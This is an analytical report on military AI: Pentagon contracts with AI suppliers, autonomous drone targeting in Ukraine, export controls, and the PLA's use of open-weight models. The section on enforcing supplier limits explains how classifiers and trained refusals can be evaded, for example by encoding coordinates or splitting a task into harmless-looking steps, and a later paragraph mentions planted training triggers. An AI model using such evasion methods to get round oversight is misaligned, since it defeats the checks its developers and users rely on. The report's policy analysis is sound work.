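The contract of 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. It also blacked out the text of a section called "System Oversight", so the public cannot tell who oversees what. None of the papers released for Google or xAI has an oversight section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified work, which may have one.

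The disputed clause would not necessarily contradict OpenAI's promise to supply only models with safety training, because a model can have that training and still refuse very few requests. The public version of ChatGPT refuses some tasks that an army may lawfully want help with, such as ranking targets for airstrikes.

### How a supplier can enforce a limit

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearance can see what happens on them. Suppose a supplier forbids surveillance of Americans, and a military analyst gives the supplier's model a million location records and asks which phones are regularly at the same address overnight. The supplier has several ways to enforce its rule, but each can miss this request.

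Contract wording gives the supplier grounds to complain or end the agreement after a breach, but the supplier has to learn of the breach in some other way. Anthropic had only its contract. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

**Control of the hosting** lets the supplier screen requests. OpenAI says it will run its own safety software on a cloud service and use classifiers, programs that score requests or answers for signs of a prohibited use. A classifier would probably detect coordinates that placed the phones in Ohio, but if the analyst replaced the coordinates with arbitrary codes, the request would look like any other sorting task. The supplier's managers without security clearance also could not read flagged requests that were classified.

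OpenAI argues that cloud hosting also prevents fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for a drone. But in Venkat and Anjali's rescue experiment, the drone could send image snippets to a larger model on the ground, and an armed drone with a radio link could do the same. Cloud hosting therefore rules out weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams the link, but not all autonomous weapons.

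**Refusals trained into the model** work even if nobody from the company is watching. However, the model has only the information the user gives it. It would probably sort the phone records regardless of whose they were, and a user can split a suspicious task into harmless-looking steps. Refusals also block legitimate work. A supplier that has promised to adjust them on request, as Google has, cannot rely on them to enforce its limits.

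OpenAI's February contract allows its engineers to work on site in places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer there could ask the analyst questions that software cannot, such as where the records came from. But a few engineers cannot monitor every user, and their main job is to help the customer use the model. Secrecy rules would also restrict whom they could tell about a breach.

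OpenAI's combination of all four is stronger than a contract alone, because its classifiers or staff might detect a breach that would let the company end the agreement. That advantage still depends on what the Pentagon lets them see.

### Employees' objections and the companies' replies

Google's employees protested again in 2026, with less success than in 2018. More than 560 published a letter against the classified deal hours before the press reported it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about a thousand had signed by early May. Some said they could not check whether their work would harm people. Another DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner, publicly called the deal "shameful" because it relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

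Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. In a public statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it was one of many companies supporting national security. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff could use to organise.

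Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The company was willing to sell Gemini to the Pentagon despite leaving the contest, which fits a distinction in Google's 2025 blog post between custom research and general-purpose technology.

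Protest had more effect at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that before the deal, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that he wanted to do the right thing even if it did not "look good" in the short term. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The stricter surveillance wording came within days of the original agreement.

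### Why the companies changed their rules

Revenue is a likely motive for OpenAI's change in 2024. Palazzolo pointed out at the time, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that the narrower rule could open a lucrative defence market, and OpenAI was already discussing work with DARPA. Revenue is a less convincing explanation for Google's change, because a contract worth at most $200 million is trivial for a company of its size, though it may have hoped for much larger ones later.

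Competition explains more of what happened in 2026. Albergotti reported that some OpenAI employees wanted the company to join GenAI.mil so that Grok would not gain an advantage. Each company that accepted the Pentagon's terms made it easier for the next to accept them and riskier to refuse. Warren cites press reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give in. But competition does not easily explain why OpenAI moved first in 2024, when Google still had its weapons pledge.

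OpenAI changed its policy under President Biden, two years before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms, so government pressure cannot explain the change. Google changed its principles two weeks after President Trump took office, but there is no public evidence that officials had demanded it. The pressure was much clearer by April 2026. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing "any lawful use" terms, and Google could argue that refusing them too would carry legal and business risks.

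The companies say they want to help democracies defend themselves. OpenAI argued that US forces need strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it too. Some of OpenAI's behaviour supports this explanation. Its project with Anduril was defensive, it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed Anthropic's designation. The explanation is less convincing for Google. Defending democracies is a reason to narrow a ban on weapons, but not to drop a pledge against surveillance that violates international norms. It also does not require a company to let the government decide how its safety filters work.

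### Whether other safety policies changed

On the day Google dropped the weapons pledge, it also published a more detailed version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers the dangers of its most capable models. The update made new recommendations for preventing the theft of models, added a procedure to limit misuse, and addressed the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control.

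OpenAI's general usage policy of October 2025 still prohibited weapons development, malicious hacking and social scoring. In July 2026 the company published separate principles for national security and law enforcement. It acknowledged "an evolution in our approach" and attributed this to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. There is no sign that either company loosened the rules that apply to the public in order to win defence work.

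## Drones in Ukraine and the spread of autonomous targeting from commercial parts

Unlike the Pentagon, which had to bargain with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for their models, drone makers in Ukraine and Russia usually don't need to negotiate with AI companies. The drone makers buy cameras and small computers made for civilian products, add image-recognition software that anyone can download, and build drones that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Both armies use such drones in combat. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and there is less evidence about them.

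### How a drone holds its target without a pilot

Many of the small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera. They depend on a radio link, which a jammer can drown out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Pilots therefore often lose control of the drone during the final approach, when steering matters most.

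"Last-mile" guidance, as soldiers call it, moves the final steering from the pilot to the drone. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the screen and locks on from beyond the jammer's range. An onboard computer then tracks the target from frame to frame and corrects the flight path. This needs no radio signal, so the jammer can no longer stop the attack by cutting the link.

Targeting software can follow an object without identifying it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone made of foam and plywood, tracks a moving patch that stands out from its background without classifying it as a tank or a truck. Other systems recognise objects. One Ukrainian product in the CSIS study was trained on open-source data to distinguish infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and can lock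 on from a kilometre away.

Some of this software began in civilian products. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes. In Russia, ZALA Aero sells software called IRRA for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting wildfires from the air. An operator of the company's Lancet attack drone told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar infers from the name that the civilian and military drones share software. The inference is reasonable, but ZALA has not published enough about its military systems to confirm it.

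### Who chooses the target

With last-stage guidance, the pilot selects the target and the drone carries out the attack, whereas an autonomous weapon does both. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* made the same distinction, finding that drones with machine vision could keep tracking a target after losing the signal but could not distinguish targets on their own.

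The distinction matters because Ukraine's own rules require a person to verify a target before any strike, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control*. A pilot who locks on to a truck has verified it. But once the drone loses its link to the pilot, nobody can call it back if the truck turns out to be an ambulance, and a simple tracker might switch to a car that passes in front. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, so last-stage guidance does not create that problem, but a shell never switches to a different target.

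The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine routinely uses groups of drones that decide among themselves when and how to strike after a person has marked the area. Whether the person has also chosen the target depends on the size of the area and what else is in it. Marking an area that contains only a bunker amounts to choosing the target, but if the area contains a village, the drones may be choosing what to hit.

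### What had been documented by late 2026

Ample evidence from soldiers, manufacturers, captured drones and published footage shows that last-stage guidance is in use. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of the fighting in 2025, describes a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone striking a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. It cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using an AI drone from the company The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

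AI played a smaller role in some famous operations than headlines suggested. Ukraine used AI-enabled drones to attack Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but the head of a Ukrainian drone training organisation told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly kept the drones stable and supported their operators.

The evidence that drones have chosen human targets comes from three cases. The earliest is a one-off Ukrainian test from around mid-2024 that became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that ten quadcopters, set to destroy whatever they met, had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed", and Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment. The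 account depends on a manufacturer with a commercial interest in showing that its product works.

The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian forces began recovering in 2025, is better documented. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence describes the drone's key feature as searching for and selecting targets autonomously. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator could take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile network. Drones recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. They reportedly carried YOLOv5, an older relative of the hiker detector's software.

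A missing modem proves that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it was choosing targets, since a drone without a link can also fly to a fixed point. The recognition software makes target selection more likely, and Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. She had changed her view since March 2025, when she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

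In the most striking incident Bondar describes, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack, which makes the incident weaker evidence of autonomous targeting.

The third case is a Russian drone attack that killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays a New York Times report that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Bondar had already reported civilian casualties from the V2U in April. Both reports can be right if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if the experts did not count drones still linked to an operator.

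Claims of a first autonomous attack are common. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone or had been operating autonomously.

Ukraine's verification rule may have restrained its forces after the 2024 test, as may the technology's unreliability. SOFX quotes an industry figure, Kokhanovskyy, as saying of the rule, "I would love to operate without that restriction," which suggests it holds back at least one person who would otherwise go further. Russia appears to have no comparable restraint. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 sets rules for civilian developers but exempts defence and security, much as the EU's AI Act does.

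### What a hit costs

Autonomous guidance is spreading because it lowers the average amount an army spends on drones for each hit. That amount is the price of a drone divided by its success rate.

The success rates come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers in the March 2025 CSIS study. Frontline operators said that most cheap FPV missions have a 10 to 15% success rate, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Several interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The Fourth Law put the price of its guidance module at $50 to $100. The example below prices the drone itself at $300, the reported initial price of the Molniya.

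| | Price per drone | Success rate | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | $300 | 10–20% | $1,500–3,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | $300 | 30–50% | $600–1,000 |
| With a guidance module | $350–400 | 70–80% | about $440–570 |

On these figures, guidance cuts an ordinary pilot's cost per hit by more than half, and possibly by 85%. The reduction is much smaller for a top pilot. An army with few experts therefore gains the most, because its average soldiers can now hit targets more often than its best pilots could before.

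The figures have weaknesses. Manufacturers profit from high success rates, and nobody has published trial data to support these. The $300 price is for a Russian drone that already has basic guidance, while the success rates come from Ukraine. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the warhead, the crew and the reconnaissance drone that found the target.

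Even if manufacturers were greatly exaggerating the 70–80% figure, an army would still save money by using the module. A $100 module raises the price of a $300 drone by a third, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a third, such as from 15% to 20% for a given pilot. With a more expensive drone, the module is a smaller share of the price, so the required improvement is smaller.

The number of Ukrainian drones with AI guidance is harder to establish than total drone production. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, when the armed forces used more than 200,000 a month. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts the country's capacity at 10 million drones a year. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million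 drones it built that year. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

Russia has gone further in making guidance standard. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now includes basic AI functions. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 and roughly 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each.

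### Where the parts come from

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. In January 2026 Bondar selected from it the 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors that came from drones and could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of all 705 parts.

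Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the vast majority of the V2U's components are Chinese. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are counts of different things. A drone's motor, battery and speed controllers are often Chinese, while the processor that runs the recognition software is more likely to come from an American company. In the V2U, the processor is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249 and its intended users as developers and students.

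A list of parts does not show what a drone can do. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI, whether or not it did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* concludes that an Nvidia module lets the Lancet seek and track objects autonomously. But when ZALA publicised a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. The database also comes from Ukraine, which has a reason to publicise Western parts because it wants Western governments to tighten their controls, although other investigators have found the same brands.

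### How the technology spreads

Trade in parts is the best-documented route. After Western governments restricted sales to Russia in 2022, direct exports fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. Bondar calls China the main conduit for Western-designed chips. According to Semafor, the Nvidia computer in the drone that killed three people in July 2026 was not on sale in Russia but was available through resale markets.

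Governments also pass on whole designs. Iran first sold Russia its Shahed attack drones, which had simple navigation, and then helped it build them at a factory in Alabuga. Russian engineers have since improved the design and added computer vision to some versions, and investigators found a Jetson Orin kit, which is American-designed AI hardware, in one Shahed.

Developers can use public software, which does not have to be smuggled. Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that they build on open-source vision software to save time and money, and the software reportedly used in the V2U is also public. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes Ukrainian volunteer groups such as Victory Drones working to lower the cost of last-stage targeting. Data is harder to obtain than code, because a model has to be trained to recognise enemy vehicles under camouflage and in bad weather.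 Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine now gives more than 100 companies access to combat footage. Russian developers also adapt open-weight language models, which raise separate questions about release.

Companies use lessons from the war in products for other customers. Skydio's older drone performed badly under Russian jamming, so its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, but designed the new model mainly for commercial and public safety customers. A police force that buys the new model therefore gets jamming resistance that Skydio developed partly for war. Ukraine blocked most arms exports early in the full-scale war, but President Zelenskyy announced in September 2025 that it would allow controlled exports.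 Foreign armies could then legally buy proven guidance systems instead of assembling their own.

Both sides also learn from captured equipment. Ukrainian manufacturers told CSIS that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the software slows copying considerably. One widely used Ukrainian system requires a PIN before each mission, so the targeting function on a captured drone is useless without it. These measures protect one company's product, but a rival can still build another from public software.

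Armed groups have used civilian drones for a decade. The Islamic State dropped small bombs from modified hobby drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Mexican cartels and Colombian guerrillas later adopted explosive drones, and UN investigators documented Iranian drone technology reaching the Houthis in Yemen. In these cases a person guided the drone or set its destination before launch. In 2025 the press reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether cartel members had joined its foreign volunteer units to learn FPV flying, which would spread skills rather than equipment.

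An armed group with FPV drones could probably afford a $100 guidance module, which would help it most against the jammers that police and armies use to protect convoys. This is a forecast based on price, but documented transfers of guidance technology mostly involve states and their suppliers.

McAuliffe (2026) argues in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives push both sides towards full autonomy. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells AI drones, told NPR that AI could make a side "10,000 times more effective", though he has a commercial interest in that claim. McAuliffe's argument about incentives is easier to test against events than these forecasts. For example, Russia removed the modem from the V2U drone, which left Ukrainian jammers with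 no signal to block.

### Why export controls miss cheap parts

Export controls are designed to cover military use, unlike the AI Act or the summit declarations. The United States, the European Union and China all have controls that apply to drone parts.

| Rules | What they restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales of chips and many other electronics to Russia, including foreign-made goods that depend on American technology | Resale through other countries |
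| European Union | Exports of listed electronics to Russia. Since 2024, exporters of sensitive goods must also make most non-EU buyers promise not to resell to Russia | A buyer can break the promise or sell to someone who made none |
| China | Since 2023, licences for some drones and parts such as infrared cameras, and a ban on exporting civilian drones for military use | Uneven enforcement between customers |

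The United States, the European Union and their allies also share a list of the goods Russia most wants for its weapons, with processors and memory chips in the top tier. Many of these goods are ordinary electronics that governments had left largely uncontrolled before 2022. Military demand therefore widened restrictions on civilian trade, whereas it narrowed the restrictions in AI companies' usage policies.

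Trade controls have not kept foreign parts out of Russian drones. In November 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found 93 foreign-made electronic components in one new Russian drone.

Data-centre chips can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a few large customers buy most of them, so a government can hope to track each shipment. The Jetson module goes to universities, robotics companies and hobbyists around the world. A distributor who sells twenty of them to an electronics shop has no reason to be suspicious, and the shop may know even less about its own customers. Each resale can also take the module into a country with different rules.

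Drone makers can also substitute parts. The Molniya's tracker needs little computing power, so its designers can use whatever processor they can find. Bondar reports that the designers chose commercial parts partly because sanctions could not easily cut off all of them. A stricter performance limit would not help much either, because the same performance is useful in a warehouse robot or a rescue drone.

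Sellers' checks face the same obstacles. Tyson's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that after Ukraine found the Jetson Orin in another Russian drone, Nvidia said the modules are not designed for military purposes and that it would cut off any distributor who violated US export controls. This threat gives distributors a reason to be careful, but Nvidia has to discover the violation first, and the clearest evidence is often a module in a wrecked drone. A distributor may also have done nothing wrong if a customer's customer sent the module to Russia.

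Foreign parts found in wrecked drones show that some get past export controls, but the controls can still disrupt production. Smuggling adds middlemen, who each take a profit and may deliver late or send the wrong part. Larger and more specialised systems suffer more from this. Kronshtadt, a Russian company that makes long-range drones with many foreign components, was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025, with sanctions among several causes. The controls may have helped push Russia away from expensive drones and towards the Molniya, which is cheaper and harder to sanction.

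China's export rules have affected Ukraine more than Russia. The CSIS study reports that China banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, while Bondar's later study describes China as Russia's main channel for chips. Such a ban can slow an army for a while, but it can also give local suppliers a guaranteed market. Ukraine has responded partly by making more of its own equipment. KSE Institute describes a shift since 2022 from commercial off-the-shelf components to Ukrainian military-grade systems for communications, navigation and autonomy.

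### What still limits these weapons

A capable drone force needs more than cheap parts. Bondar argues in her 2026 study that training decides battlefield outcomes more than hardware does. Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network, runs drone courses that usually last two to three months. In 2024 the Russian defence ministry set up a specialised unit, Rubicon, whose pilots also teach at the front. Ukrainian units noticed the resulting abrupt changes in Russian tactics, including attacks on the antennas and supply lines that support Ukrainian drones.

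She found earlier that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, but that training covers only how to lock on and let the drone finish the attack. Crews still have to find targets, plan routes, maintain equipment and avoid their own side's jammers, which a Ukrainian commander named as a frequent problem. An operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone described receiving 15 to 20 pages of minute-by-minute instructions for a single mission. An armed group could buy the module much more easily than it could recruit the intelligence staff who write such a plan.

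Limited supply also constrains armed groups, but this protects an army in the field better than it protects a politician or a substation. Ukraine's army uses more drones in a day than most armed groups could assemble in a year. With a 70–80% success rate, a group with only ten drones might get seven or eight hits, which would be enough for an assassination or an attack on a power station but not for holding territory.

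Electronic warfare still works against guided drones before they lock on. A long-range jammer can cut the link while the pilot is still searching for a target, though some Ukrainian drones can now hold their course through a jammed area. Jamming the control link does nothing against drones like the later V2Us. The 2026 LB.ua interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped") discusses how electronic warfare may lose its effectiveness and what dummy targets can achieve instead.

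Armies use decoys to exploit the weaknesses of image recognition. The hiker detector was already poor at detecting people who kept still, and a military detector has to find enemies who are deliberately hiding. Ukrainian manufacturers say their software can recognise many decoys, but they also have to retrain it constantly as Russian forces change their camouflage. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Without a steady supply of new combat footage, an army's software would get worse at telling targets from decoys. If the army still let its drones choose targets, some of the mistaken strikes would hit civilians.

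## Military use of openly released AI models

Armed forces can download large language models as easily as image-recognition software. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, among others, publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone can run and modify these "open-weight" models without asking the developer. Meta's terms forbade military use of its Llama models, but researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) adapted one anyway. Meta then allowed American defence users to use Llama, and the PLA has since looked for suppliers who can install Chinese open-weight models.

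### ChatBIT and Meta's change of policy

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions for intelligence work and operational decisions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the paper to wider notice that November. ChatBIT reportedly outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the PLA used the tool. They mentioned strategic planning and command decisions only as possible future uses.

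Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that most models train on. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama had already gained its general abilities from training on at least a trillion tokens, and adapting a model to a new subject can take much less data. The paper shows that researchers close to the PLA could get Llama and retrain it, but not that the retrained model worked well. Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC also wrote about using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another Chinese paper described using Llama for policing.

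Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The company told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised.

Three days after the Reuters report, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to the ban. According to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*, Meta did the same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The early uses were mostly office work. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, though the contractor Scale AI was also training it to help plan operations. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises.

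Meta had probably planned the change before the ChatBIT story appeared, although the timing makes the announcement look like a reply. It could hardly have arranged more than a dozen partnerships over a weekend. The old ban did not stop the ChatBIT team. It had most force against companies like Lockheed Martin, which Meta could sue and which would not want to build a product on a licence they were breaking, so Meta's exception lifted the ban for the users most likely to have obeyed it.

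### Why a licence cannot bind a foreign army

A company that licenses a model has to enforce the licence itself, by discovering a breach and then finding a court with power over the user. Meta learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper, but no paper would alert it to a secret project. American courts generally cannot hear claims about a foreign state's military activities, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to delete its software at an American company's request.

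Meta cannot cut off a user's access to an open-weight model, as a developer that hosts its model can by closing an account, because the model runs on the user's own computers. Meta also cannot recall the files. It released the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers it had approved, but someone posted the weights publicly within about a week.

Removing a model from the products that contain it is also difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, compared it with removing Huawei's equipment from American phone networks, for which Congress set up a $5 billion programme. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

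A Chinese licence could in theory bind the PLA better than a foreign one, since both parties are subject to the same courts. In December 2024, DeepSeek released its V3 model under a licence that forbade military use. A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

### The PLA and Chinese open-weight models

In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour on support missions. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes it as powered by DeepSeek. According to Norinco's more detailed account in Asia Times, the vehicle combines civilian self-driving software with a DeepSeek language model for processing information and making decisions. The civilian software, rather than the DeepSeek model, probably does the driving.

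Military purchasing records from 2024 to 2026 are better evidence of what the PLA wants. The two House committees collected these records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises five of them.

| Date of notice | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
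| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range, including "intelligent attack" |

The notices describe what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In some notices the models are interchangeable, so the PLA would lose little if it could no longer use one developer's models.

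The records also do not show whether the developers helped. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the PLA can use an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers without paying Alibaba, its developer. Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen, and DeepSeek did not respond (DroneXL (2025)). The committees cite several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

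Chinese military researchers also learn from closed American models, even though the developers keep the weights secret. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which describe distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered their military source code too sensitive for outside models, so they trained a Chinese model to run entirely inside military networks, using summaries of software code that they had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a closed model.

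### Khlaaf and colleagues on surveillance and targeting

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has led to the neglect of surveillance and targeting. They think the same preoccupation led to reporting rules for the largest models and to proposals to keep model weights secret. Israel's Lavender system is not a foundation model, but they see it as a precedent for turning personal data into target lists. They also cite Primer, a contractor that advertises software for automatically writing targeting reports from public sources.

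A test for help with biological weapons would not have flagged ChatBIT, a tool that answers questions for intelligence officers. None of the five PLA notices concerns biological weapons either.

Khlaaf and colleagues also want policymakers to treat personal information in training data as a national security risk. Companies train commercial models on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers, and attackers can recover some of it by prompting the model. A 2024 executive order restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries, but it did not cover models trained on such data.

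There is less evidence that militaries extract personal information from openly released models. The ChatBIT team added its own military data to Llama, and the published account does not mention any personal information recovered from the model. A model's information about individuals is patchy, mixed with inventions and goes out of date, so an army that wanted to know where someone lives would do better to buy the records. A model is more useful for sorting through personal data that an army already has, and it can do that even if its developer removed every name from the training data. Removing personal information from training data would therefore protect privacy but do little to prevent targeting.

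Khlaaf and colleagues also consider keeping weights secret futile, because attackers can extract a model's parameters through ordinary queries. Researchers have so far recovered only a small part of a large commercial model this way. Distillation is more practical but copies only some of a model's behaviour, so secrecy can still delay a rival.

Nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial AI model, so an enemy could plant flawed training examples or a hidden trigger that makes the model fail in combat. This risk applies to the Chinese military when it builds on Meta's Llama as much as to an American contractor that builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

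### Gupta and Reddie on computing power

The "LLM mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this belief shaped American policy because officials can count chips and inspect shipments but cannot easily measure intent or military effect.

Some AI weapons need little computing power. Ukraine, for example, runs small vision models on the same kind of Nvidia computer that has been found in Russian drones. Another example is Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset that can be used to train a detector to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

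Gupta and Reddie also trace how the policy changed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Within four months a new administration announced that it would drop the rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had to show the sales were safe, because no official text defined the military harm the controls were meant to prevent.

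One definition of AI weaponisation covers the intentional use of AI to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. It also covers any system that is immediately capable of these things, whatever its developer intended. It would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can find military targets. The definition does not take computing power into account.

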